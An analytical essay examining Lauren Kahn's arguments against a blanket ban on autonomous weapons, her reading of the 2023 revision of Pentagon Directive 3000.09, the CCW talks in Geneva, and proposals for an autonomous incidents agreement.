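# Lauren Kahn on banning autonomous weapons and on Pentagon Directive 3000.09

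## Who Lauren Kahn is and what the argument is about

Lauren Kahn, an American analyst of military technology, doubts that an outright ban on autonomous weapons would work. In *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023), she argued that such bans risk missing the autonomous systems armed forces most commonly use, leaving loopholes for any state that wants to go ahead anyway. She prefers smaller steps, such as norms, agreed procedures between rival militaries, and national rules based on how autonomous a weapon is. She considers the Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, a model.

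Many governments and campaigners want a binding treaty instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban. Other treaty advocates would prohibit only some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Diplomats have been discussing the question in Geneva since 2014, and much of the discussion has been about how to define the terms.

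### Kahn, Horowitz and the Pentagon office

Kahn earned a degree in international relations from the University of Pennsylvania in 2019 and a master's in computer and information technology there in 2023. As an undergraduate, she was a research assistant to Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies how military innovations spread. She researched precision-guided weapons, according to Krueger's 2025 profile of Horowitz in Penn's alumni magazine. Kahn then became a research fellow at Perry World House, the university's global policy centre, which Horowitz has directed since 2020 with a break for government service. She then moved to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and later to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where she is a senior research analyst.

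CSET also lent her to the Pentagon for a time as a policy adviser in the office for Force Development and Emerging Capabilities. According to a later biography on the website LLRX, she worked with outside partners on policies and norms for AI and autonomy, and helped turn strategy into budget decisions inside the department.

Horowitz used to run that office. In spring 2022 the Biden administration chose him to lead its forerunner, the new Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. Jordan Schneider, introducing his interview with Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, notes that Horowitz oversaw the office that rewrote Directive 3000.09. Under the revised directive, of 25 January 2023, officials are to send requests for senior review (the extra approval that some autonomous weapons need) to the attention of that office's director. In July 2023 Horowitz announced his promotion to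 deputy assistant secretary, in charge of an enlarged office, and by August 2024 he was back at Penn.

Kahn arrived later. She was still at the Council on Foreign Relations in April 2023, when she joined an online discussion hosted by the research organisation GovAI. She probably went to the Pentagon after March 2024, since Tyler McBrien of Lawfare introduced her only as a CSET analyst in the podcast *Governing the Use of Autonomous Weapons and AI in Warfare* (2024). She recalls visiting the chief of staff of Lloyd Austin, Biden's defence secretary, while she worked in the building, so she had started before the administration ended in January 2025. According to Krueger's profile, she was still on assignment that spring. By June she and Horowitz were publishing together again, and she was using her CSET title. Neither of her biographies gives exact dates, and her start date in particular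 is an inference. If it is right, she and Horowitz overlapped in the office by a few months at most.

So Kahn wrote about the revision in 2023 as an outsider, not as an official defending her own work. But her former teacher ran the office, and the Council on Foreign Relations lists articles the two wrote together in December 2021 and March 2022. That connection is a reason to check her praise of the directive against its text.

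She sets out most of her argument in four texts. Three came before her time at the Pentagon, one came after it, and none dates from the assignment itself:

- *A Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical for U.S. Global Leadership* (Council on Foreign Relations, 8 June 2022), written while the Pentagon was preparing the revision. She already describes the American policy as more nuanced than an outright ban.
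- *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive* (Lawfare, 20 March 2023), her main account of the revision.
- *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (Foreign Affairs, 6 June 2023), on what states should do when an autonomous system causes an accident.
- *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, 14 October 2026), written with Horowitz after both had left government.

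### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Kahn uses the Pentagon's definitions, from the glossary of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An autonomous weapon system is one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further input from its operator. The idea predates the current alarm about it. In the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could already detect, attack and destroy enemy radars, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes it as arguably autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. More recently, in February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly find, choose and strike a target without an operator, even where jamming has cut the radio link.

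Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of these. The machine still selects the targets, but the design lets a person end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships, fits the description. When more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that picks them out and fires at them. Horowitz used the Phalanx as his example when he told Schneider that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s.

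A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Horowitz's example is a radar-guided missile. A pilot believes an enemy radar is a legitimate target and fires. After flying some distance, the missile turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. He points out that nobody supervises the missile after launch, and that the radar might be on top of a school.

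That missile and the Harpy do much the same thing in flight, but somebody chose the specific radar the missile attacks, while the Harpy's operator chose only a kind of target. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Pentagon's categories depend much more on the operator's role than on how sophisticated the technology is. In its primer, it also matches the categories to a popular shorthand, in which a person is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one and "out of the loop" when the weapon acts alone.

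The same machine can therefore change category without any change to its hardware. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, and the firm has marketed them with an operator "on the loop". Yet according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator still makes the final decision on each target, so users run a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. Outsiders may also be unable to tell which mode a force used. A 2021 UN report described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone engaging retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to its operators. Some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

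The boundary is blurred on paper too. The glossary counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a particular model of tank. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The definition doesn't settle whether the swarm can now hunt for them one by one and still count as semi-autonomous. Writing in 2026, Kahn and Horowitz conclude from blurred lines like this that autonomy is a spectrum, and that people should ask "How autonomous is it?" instead of whether a weapon is autonomous.

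### Autonomy, AI and decision support

In several of these texts, Kahn complains that people treat autonomy and AI as the same thing. Autonomy, as Kahn and Horowitz use the word, is the discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. AI is one way of providing that discretion, and the most likely way in a modern system. The Phalanx follows fixed, deterministic rules. A newer loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area before it strikes, might instead use an image classifier trained on pictures of Russian tanks to check one image after another until it finds a match. Both are autonomous. When the Pentagon released the revised directive, an official said that some future autonomous weapons would still have no AI (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

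Many military uses of AI also have nothing to do with autonomous weapons. In 2023 Kahn listed examples from the war in Ukraine, including translation, deepfake propaganda and facial recognition of soldiers killed in action. A rule written for "AI weapons" could therefore cover many uses that nobody meant to ban and still allow the Phalanx.

The confusion has already had practical effects. In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic, partly over the use of its model Claude in "fully autonomous weapons", a term that does not appear in the directive's glossary. Kahn and Horowitz attribute part of the dispute to the difference between that term and the Pentagon's own terminology. They add that large language models currently have no clear operational value in autonomous weapons and would make such weapons much harder to test.

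Kahn and Horowitz also distinguish weapons from decision-support systems, the software that helps commanders find or rank targets. They divide military action into three stages: the decision to start an operation, the targeting process during it, and the use of a particular weapon against a particular target. Decision support belongs to the second stage. One example is the American Maven Smart System, a dashboard that gathers intelligence from many sources and can recommend courses of action. The Gospel, the Israeli system that drew attention during the war in Gaza, also counts as decision support under this scheme. By mid-December 2023 Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, and the military said it had used AI to select many of them. If people approved those targets and then passed them to crews, the Gaza case did not involve an autonomous weapon, even though it did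 more than any other to alarm the public about AI in war.

That is correct by definition, but it excludes a large worry from the debate without answering it. A commander who approves whatever the screen recommends has only formally selected the target. Horowitz told Schneider that he worries less about a rogue drone swarm than about senior leaders who trust AI tools too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Just Security raises the related difficulty that once many weapons and sensors work as one network, the autonomy may no longer be in anything that counts as a weapon system under the directive.

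### The directive and the Geneva talks

Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012, is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It sets out how the department must design, test, approve and use such systems. It binds only the Department of Defense. Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the 2023 text with Human Rights Watch, stresses that the directive does not apply to the CIA, border control or law enforcement.

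Countries discuss international rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. Its restrictions on particular weapons are in five separate protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A deal on autonomous weapons could become a sixth.

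In 2013 the parties agreed to discuss the subject under the name lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), and informal meetings of experts began the next year. A formal Group of Governmental Experts replaced those meetings in 2017. Its members speak for their governments. They examine the technology, the law and the ethics, and work on draft text, but they cannot create obligations. Only the parties to the convention can decide to open negotiations or adopt a protocol.

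They decide by consensus, which means that a proposal passes only if no state objects. States can often get a draft weakened beforehand just by threatening to object. The United States does not support a ban on LAWS, and under this rule its objection alone could stop one.

Landmines are an example. In 1996 the parties to the CCW tightened its rules on mines but could not agree to ban them. The states that wanted a ban concluded the Ottawa Convention among themselves in 1997, outside the CCW. Natalie Nunn, a legal consultant, recounts this history in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) and concludes that waiting for consensus can mean accepting whatever the most reluctant states will tolerate. But a treaty made outside the CCW binds only the states that join it and stay in, and several European countries announced or pursued plans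 to leave the Ottawa Convention in 2025.

A forum that works by consensus can still ban a weapon, as this one did with blinding lasers before armies had come to rely on them. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because some have been in service for four decades and the parties have struggled even to say which systems they are talking about. The expert group did recently agree on how to characterise LAWS, though not yet on a definition, ahead of a conference in November 2026. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) wrote in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, a week before the conference, that the parties were to decide there whether to negotiate a treaty at all.

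## Why Kahn doubts a blanket ban, and what she would have instead

Kahn expects autonomous weapons to cause accidents, but she objects to a blanket ban because it would need a definition that sorts every weapon into "autonomous" or "not autonomous". She doubts that such a definition would catch the right weapons.

Kahn begins with the common confusion of AI with autonomy. In 2023 she complained that this confusion made good AI policy harder to write, and she gave the UN talks as a major example.

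Autonomy also comes in degrees. In their October 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Kahn and Horowitz trace it to 1916, when the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. built a light-chasing "electric dog" and promised that boats and torpedoes would one day guide themselves the same way. In the Second World War, the Norden bombsight combined optics, a computer and an autopilot to fly a bomber towards its target. In Vietnam, American bombs steered themselves onto bridges that people had chosen. Each device took over a little more of the work, and it is hard to say which one made weapons autonomous. Kahn and Horowitz think a weapon's degree of autonomy also depends on the choices people make when they use it.

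As a result, people may think they are discussing the same thing when one has in mind a cruise missile that can operate without GPS and another a Terminator-like machine that decides whom to kill. Diplomats have the same trouble. The Geneva expert group adopted its latest report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), and has still agreed only on a characterisation of LAWS.

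Kahn therefore warns about bans that miss common weapons and leave loopholes. She makes the point in one sentence of her 2023 article, without a worked example, so it is worth testing a ban against some actual weapons.

### Where the line would fall

Suppose a treaty used the Pentagon's wording and banned any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage" targets without further intervention by an operator.

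| Weapon | Who picks the target | Would the ban cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided bomb | The people who aim the laser | No |
| Loitering munition sent at a chosen target | The operator, before launch | No |
| Loitering munition sent to search an area | The munition | Yes |
| Patriot or Phalanx in automatic mode | The software, with a person watching | Yes |
| Drone that finds its own targets | The drone | Yes |

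A laser-guided bomb steers towards a spot of laser light that somebody keeps on the target. The definition excludes even weapons that act more independently than this. In 2022 Kahn listed among them "fire-and-forget" bombs and loitering munitions that wait for the right moment to hit a target a person has designated.

A loitering munition sent to search an area, though, crosses the line. Israel's Harpy can hover for up to nine hours looking for radars to attack. The think tank CEPA notes that people often cite it as fully autonomous, but that it stays predictable because it attacks only within an area and a radio frequency range set by its operator. A newer munition with suitable software could do either job, so whether it was legal would depend on its orders.

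A government could exploit this loophole by building thousands of such munitions and declaring that its operators always choose the target. Other governments would struggle to prove otherwise. According to *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, outsiders cannot readily verify whether a drone is flying itself or obeying a remote pilot, because the difference lies mostly in software.

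A literal ban would take away weapons that protect ships and bases. The Pentagon fielded the Phalanx and the Patriot, an air-defence missile system, in the 1980s, and both can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. Governments that own such systems would surely ask for an exemption, perhaps for defensive weapons or for those with a human supervisor. That exemption would need its own definition, and a state could try to claim that it covers a new attack drone.

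The last row is the easy case, because the ban would plainly cover such weapons. Castellanos-Jankiewicz recounts that two years ago, a swarm of ten drones hit a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two combatants. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets and that everything in the chosen area would die. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also reports that weapons of this kind killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

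Much of the autonomy now used in Ukraine does not fit neatly into any of the rows. Russian jamming kept cutting the link between Ukrainian pilots and their attack drones, so some drones now carry software that can finish the attack alone over the last kilometre or so. Horowitz told Schneider that armies facing heavy jamming need this capability. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian raid on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens. But according to Just Security, the drones could keep flying after losing the signal, identify and rank targets by computer vision, and detonate by themselves. If choosing the group counts as selecting the target, the ban does not cover these drones.

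The test supports most of Kahn's complaint. The ban would prohibit a ship's last defence against missiles and would probably allow the Spiderweb drones. But it would also prohibit the Bakhmut swarm, the sort of weapon campaigners most want to stop. A ban with unclear boundaries can still be useful. Speed, like autonomy, is a matter of degree, and countries still have speed limits. Kahn's argument is much stronger against a blanket ban than against a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

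Kahn cannot think the definition is unusable, because Directive 3000.09, her model of good regulation, relies on the same wording. If Pentagon officials misclassify a weapon under the directive, it goes through an unnecessary review or skips a necessary one. The same mistake under a ban would make a state give up a weapon it was entitled to keep, or let it keep a forbidden one.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "fully autonomous weapons"

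Kahn and Horowitz cite the rupture between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 as a recent example of confused terms. The Pentagon had reportedly asked AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapon systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, granted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons.

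The Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" includes the Phalanx. Amodei can hardly have meant that gun, which has worked without AI for forty years. He may have meant unsupervised weapons, or weapons that a model like Claude would control from launch to strike. Horowitz told Schneider that nobody knows what Anthropic means by the phrase, but he otherwise found its position reasonable. As far as he knew, the Pentagon wasn't trying to get weapons run by large language models from Anthropic, so the two were fighting over a request that might come later.

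That partly supports Kahn's case. The two sides disagreed less about weapons than their quarrel suggested, and common terms might have made this obvious sooner. But they would not have settled the argument over surveillance or whether a supplier may rule out lawful uses of its product. Amodei's point about reliability would also still apply, because a model that makes too many mistakes to choose targets will make them whatever the weapon is called.

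Kahn and Horowitz also conclude, more broadly, that the debates over autonomous weapons and frontier AI safety are about different problems. A weapon has to run its software "at the edge", meaning on its own hardware, which suits a narrow task with clear limits, such as recognising one type of tank. The safety debate is about models with a very wide range of abilities. Horowitz told Schneider that a weapon that selects its own targets generally has no data link, so a model that runs only in the cloud cannot control it.

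Kahn and Horowitz believe the mix-up is already affecting legislation. They write that Congress is anxious about AI after the companies' latest safety warnings, and that the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill contains dozens of pages of detailed rules on the Pentagon's use of AI and autonomous weapons.

How long the two problems stay separate depends on the technology. Kahn and Horowitz's doubts about large language models in weapons apply only to the present. A general-purpose model that could run on board a drone would bring the worries about frontier AI into the weapons debate. Horowitz doubts that such a weapon would pass the Pentagon's review, which is some reassurance about American drones, but the review doesn't cover other countries' drones.

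### An agreement about accidents

In 2022 Kahn said she wanted rules "more binding than high-level ethics principles and more nuanced than outright bans". She had in mind Directive 3000.09, which she praised for assigning responsibilities to officials instead of just stating principles. Rules like these bind only the government that issues them, and that government can rewrite them. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update of the directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

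For dealings between states, she proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement. Her 2023 article on this opens with a collision over the Black Sea. On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighter jets intercepted an MQ-9 Reaper, an American surveillance drone, in international airspace. As Kahn tells it, they harassed the drone for nearly half an hour, flying close and dumping fuel over its wings and sensors. One jet then clipped the propeller, forcing the drone's operators to crash it into the sea, and Russia gave both pilots medals.

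People directed the Reaper's every move, including the crash. Kahn worries about its autonomous successors, which may have nobody directing them. She argues that states have no established protocol for an accident involving such a machine, and that they need one to help them avoid a conflict neither side wants.

Such an accident would be hard to interpret. A naval captain can follow an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", an example from CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). An autonomous ship will follow its programming even when doing so makes no sense to its own commanders. The other side sees a ship open fire and has to guess whether somebody ordered the attack, somebody programmed it or something broke.

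Kahn's model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to set rules for how their ships and aircraft should behave when they met. It did not require either navy to give up any ships. CNAS's 2024 report credits it with making collisions and near-collisions rarer and less severe, though Soviet warships were still "shouldering" American ones in the 1980s.

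Horowitz and Paul Scharre, another American specialist on autonomous weapons, had already suggested copying it for autonomous systems. They proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in the 2021 CNAS report, more than two years before Kahn's article. But Kahn had been working on the broader approach before that report. In September 2020, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) argued in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that confidence-building measures could help manage the risks of military AI. States use these measures, such as sharing information or giving notice of exercises, to avoid a war by accident. Horowitz and Kahn (2021) returned to the subject in *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI*, which was addressed to the incoming president and came out the same day as the CNAS report.

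Kahn asks for basic guidelines, more openness and ways out of a crisis. Horowitz and Scharre had gone into more detail about what states might agree to:

- Rules of the road for autonomous craft that meet another country's forces, mainly at sea and in the air. States could, for instance, program armed systems to fire only if someone fires on them first.
- Advance information about deployments of autonomous systems in disputed areas.
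- Talks between the two militaries when something goes wrong, possibly over a hotline.

They also considered lights, paint or radio signals that would show how autonomous a craft is, and areas where no autonomous system may go. They thought that the agreement could be useful without being legally binding, but that the parties would probably need to write it down.

Rules about behaviour have a clear advantage over a ban because the parties could check at least some of them by watching, without first agreeing on what counts as autonomous. The crew of a passing ship can see whether a drone keeps its distance or shoots first, even though they can't see its code.

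Kahn thought 2023 was the right time to set rules because armies were beginning to find the technology useful, but rules could still influence how it developed. She also thought these rules could build on the model regulations for uncrewed aircraft that the UN's civil aviation agency was drafting.

An Autonomous Incidents Agreement is meant to keep two militaries from starting a war by accident, which is a different aim from that of people who want a ban. It doesn't forbid any weapon, so a state could comply fully and keep building swarms like the one at Bakhmut. It also wouldn't protect soldiers or civilians from an attack that a government intended.

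### What later work on the idea found

CNAS took the proposal further in 2023, with a $100,000 grant from the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge and a second $100,000 donation for a workshop. Officials, officers, diplomats and AI researchers spent a day on a draft paper. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that one of them said more hours had probably gone into such measures that day than in all the years before.

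The project soon stopped distinguishing autonomous systems from remotely piloted ones and covered all uncrewed systems, because a rival cannot tell the two apart from a distance. This supports Kahn's doubts about a ban on autonomous weapons. It also suggests that if an agreement covered only "autonomous" incidents, the two sides would argue after a collision over whether it applied.

The researchers also found that existing agreements did little to cover uncrewed craft. Thomas Shugart, a retired submarine officer who led the workshop discussions with Scharre, noted that a 2014 memorandum between the United States and China appears to exclude uncrewed warships by its definitions. It tells commanders not to shine lasers at the other side's personnel, but contains no guidance against blinding a drone's sensors. Shugart (2024) also points out in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the Russian pilots'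 behaviour towards the Reaper would have violated the US-Russian Incidents at Sea Agreement if the aircraft had had a crew.

Closing that gap would probably not have saved the drone. CNAS's 2024 report, which came out of the same project, concludes that confidence-building measures likely would not have prevented the collision, because nothing stops a state that wants to break an agreement. Moscow's decision to award the pilots medals for what they had done supports that conclusion. Kahn's opening example therefore shows a gap in the rules, but it is weak evidence that better rules would help. An accident that neither government wanted would support her argument better.

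Agreements elsewhere have had mixed results. The United States and China have had agreements on encounters at sea since 1998, but dangerous incidents have continued. India and China had promised to restrict their military build-up along their border, but their troops still fought deadly clashes there from 2020. Those agreements may have kept the death toll down, since the troops fought with fists and clubs instead of guns.

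The 2024 report recommends starting small. The United States would first declare, alone or with allies, that it will apply such measures to its own uncrewed craft. It would then seek modest additions to its agreements with China. Last, it would seek a fuller deal that includes shared radio frequencies and a promise not to blind each other's navigation sensors. The only outright ban in that deal would be on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or submarines. Either side could suspend the rest of the deal at any time.

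China may not want even that much. Shugart writes that Beijing seems to treat military hotlines as a reward for good American behaviour, and tries to discourage American operations near its coast by making them feel risky. If China finds that risk useful, it has less reason to sign an agreement that reduces it.

The measures may also fail in a full-blown crisis, when each side might prefer to attack the other's drones because no one is aboard. Shugart draws this conclusion from exercises like the workshop's, which was set in 2030. In it, Chinese and American forces faced each other around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, with large numbers of autonomous craft on both sides, and participants played out the crisis under different sets of rules. Shugart still thinks the measures are worth having in calmer times, since they could prevent some crises from starting.

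Governments could sign an agreement like this without giving up any weapons, but it is still only a suggestion. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a recent article in the Texas National Security Review, again proposes it as something states could do. So far, according to the article, sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy.

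## Kahn's reading of the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09

Pentagon directives run for ten years, after which the department must update, renew or cancel them. Directive 3000.09 would reach that limit in November 2022, and that June Kahn set out what she wanted from the new version. The 2012 text predated the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, so she asked for direct references to them, especially in the guidelines for testing weapons and training operators. It also predated the department's new technology offices, and she wanted the update to explain their role in reviewing weapons. She also hoped for more transparent systems and "positive human control".

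The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 revision made most of the changes Kahn wanted. It lists all five principles, under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. No AI-enabled weapon can pass the senior review without meeting them. The Emerging Capabilities Policy Office receives requests for review, and the Chief Digital and AI Officer issues guidance on testing. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data, and the armed services must certify that their operators know how to use it.

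The exception is "positive human control", which the revision did not adopt. It kept the looser 2012 standard of appropriate levels of human judgment, though it does require controls that trained operators can understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

### How the senior review works

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons alike, but many of them don't need the senior review. The exemptions are:

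- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The exemptions for defensive weapons apply only if the targets are objects, such as missiles or drones. The Phalanx therefore does not need the review, but a supervised gun that selected people as targets would.

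All other autonomous weapons need approval twice.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that operators can exercise it |
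| Testing | Plans are ready | Results cover realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

For example, a loitering munition already in service that attacks only the tank its operator has picked is semi-autonomous and has never needed the review. If the army added software that let it search an area and attack any tank of a certain model, the munition would be choosing its own targets, because a model of tank is not a specific target group. It would then need the review, even if it kept its old mode. The defensive exemptions would not apply, because the munition is used to attack tanks, not to protect anything.

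If the army is unsure whether the upgrade needs the review, it can ask the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, a new panel of Pentagon officials and military staff. It then applies for the first approval. The three officials check that the munition is designed to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and to break off or ask for further instructions if it can't. They also check that the design and the plans for its use account for the risk to anything that isn't a target.

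Once the officials approve, the army develops and tests the upgrade, then applies again before fielding it. This time the officials look for evidence that the safeguards work, that operators understand the munition's limits and that engineers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly. The approval covers only the uses they considered. If the army later wants the munition to attack trucks, or to work in cities instead of open desert, it must repeat both stages if the change is substantial.

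All this depends, as a ban would, on someone classifying the upgraded munition as autonomous. Officials are supposed to document any decision that a weapon is exempt from the review, and commanders may not use an exempt weapon in ways that would require it. But these checks are internal, so an outsider would have trouble discovering a mistake.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver removes the senior officials' approval and their list of checks, but the directive's separate rules on testing and legal review still apply, as they do to exempt weapons.

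### More clarification than change

In her Lawfare article, Kahn judged the revision "substantively not that different from the original". She thought its value was that it made the policy clearer. Horowitz told reporters the revision was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Garamone also reported for the Pentagon that the core of the directive was unchanged.

A comparison of the 2012 and 2023 versions mostly supports Kahn's reading. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which FAS quotes, referred to a "human operator". The revision dropped the word "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

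Some of the other changes matter more. The 2012 exemption for defensive weapons covered only the defence of crewed installations and platforms, and the revision extended it to uncrewed craft. As navies and air forces buy more drones, the exemption will cover more weapons. The revision also removed a sentence requiring semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed not to choose new targets after losing contact with their operators. A weapon designed to choose new targets in that situation would still count as autonomous under the definitions, so the practical effect is probably small. Still, jamming makes loss of contact common, and the older text dealt with it directly.

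Kahn stresses the rule on modified weapons like the munition above. Software updates can change what a weapon does long after an army has bought it. A review limited to new weapons would miss these changes, and Kahn thinks the explicit rule lets the technology develop while keeping it covered by the regulation. The rule seems to be the revision's most useful addition.

She also credits the revision with "a clear distinction between AI and autonomy". The text does treat AI as an optional component of a weapon. Weapons that contain it must meet extra requirements, while the under secretary for research and engineering oversees testable requirements for the non-AI parts. But the glossary defines neither "artificial intelligence" nor "autonomy", so readers have to infer the distinction from how the rules apply. That may be enough for a Pentagon engineer, but it does less to clear up the public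 confusion that Kahn complains about.

Kahn hopes that the working group and the flowcharts will "demystify" the process. She reports that some Pentagon leaders had seen the 2012 review as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous weapons at all, a problem that both measures address. A flowchart helps officials work out whether a weapon needs the review. The working group can also answer that question and warn a service about likely objections before senior officials see the application. The group only advises, and its members are all government employees or serving officers.

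Kahn writes that the update would "establish transparent governance", but while outsiders can read the questions that officials must ask about a weapon, they can't learn which weapons the officials have considered or how they decided. In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system".

### Was the 2012 directive a moratorium?

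Kahn says Human Rights Watch "mischaracterized" the 2012 directive as "the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons". She says the policy did not restrict development or use. It had a ten-year life, as all Pentagon directives did, but some observers took this to mean that the department was only postponing its pursuit of killer robots.

Kahn is right that the directive was not a moratorium. According to FAS, its guidelines were meant to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead a weapon to attack something by mistake. Those are safety rules that don't reject autonomous weapons in principle. The directive also explained how to get a lethal autonomous weapon approved, and the Pentagon could have started developing one as soon as the right officials agreed.

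But the 2012 text did restrict development and use. It let the services pursue semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defensive weapons that didn't select people as targets, and non-lethal autonomous weapons for use against equipment through ordinary channels. Anything else needed approval from three top officials before development and again before fielding. Horowitz described the revised policy more carefully when he told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Kahn uses similar wording later in her article, and it also fits the 2012 version.

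Human Rights Watch was therefore right that the Pentagon could not simply go ahead with lethal autonomous weapons, even if "moratorium" overstated the obstacle. It is hard to tell how much the review held anyone back. In 2022 Kahn wrote that nobody had yet developed or proposed a system that would have needed it. There may have been little demand for such weapons. Kahn also reports that some Pentagon leaders saw the review as a barrier, so it may also have discouraged people from proposing them.

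Kahn adds that the misreading contributed to the creation of Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for a ban. It can't have been the original cause, because the founding organisations met in October 2012, a month before the Pentagon issued the directive. The public launch came after the directive, in April 2013.

### The "(semi-) autonomous" sentence

Kahn also writes, citing the Congressional Research Service, that the United States was not developing "(semi-) autonomous weapons systems" as of 2019. This conflicts with the directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons, which covers most precision-guided munitions. The United States was developing such munitions at the time.

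She quotes a much narrower claim from the research service, that "no weapon system is known to have gone through the senior-level review". Semi-autonomous weapons don't need that review, so the claim isn't evidence that the Pentagon wasn't developing them. It doesn't rule out autonomous weapons either, since the Phalanx and the Patriot were in service under the exemption for defensive weapons. Kahn probably meant that no American weapon was known to have reached the level of autonomy that requires the review.

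She makes a related mistake in her 2022 article, where she writes that the directive does not apply to "fire-and-forget" bombs. The directive's glossary lists such munitions among the semi-autonomous weapons. They must meet its standards for testing and training, and are exempt only from the senior review. Neither mistake affects her main argument, but both make the directive seem to cover less than it does.

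### The directive in 2026

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. CSIS points out that this puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle tied to advances in AI. Previously, its only regular deadline was the ten-year limit. The memorandum also reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements and told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

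The deadline alarmed Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a rapid update, especially if it shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgment. He warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths, which might lead allied countries to close their bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy might provoke such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon.

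Horowitz was calmer. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the current version could adapt to new technology and that he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons. That is a reasonable expectation of commanders, since an unreliable drone could attack their own side, but officials might still test weapons less carefully during a war or under political pressure to field them quickly.

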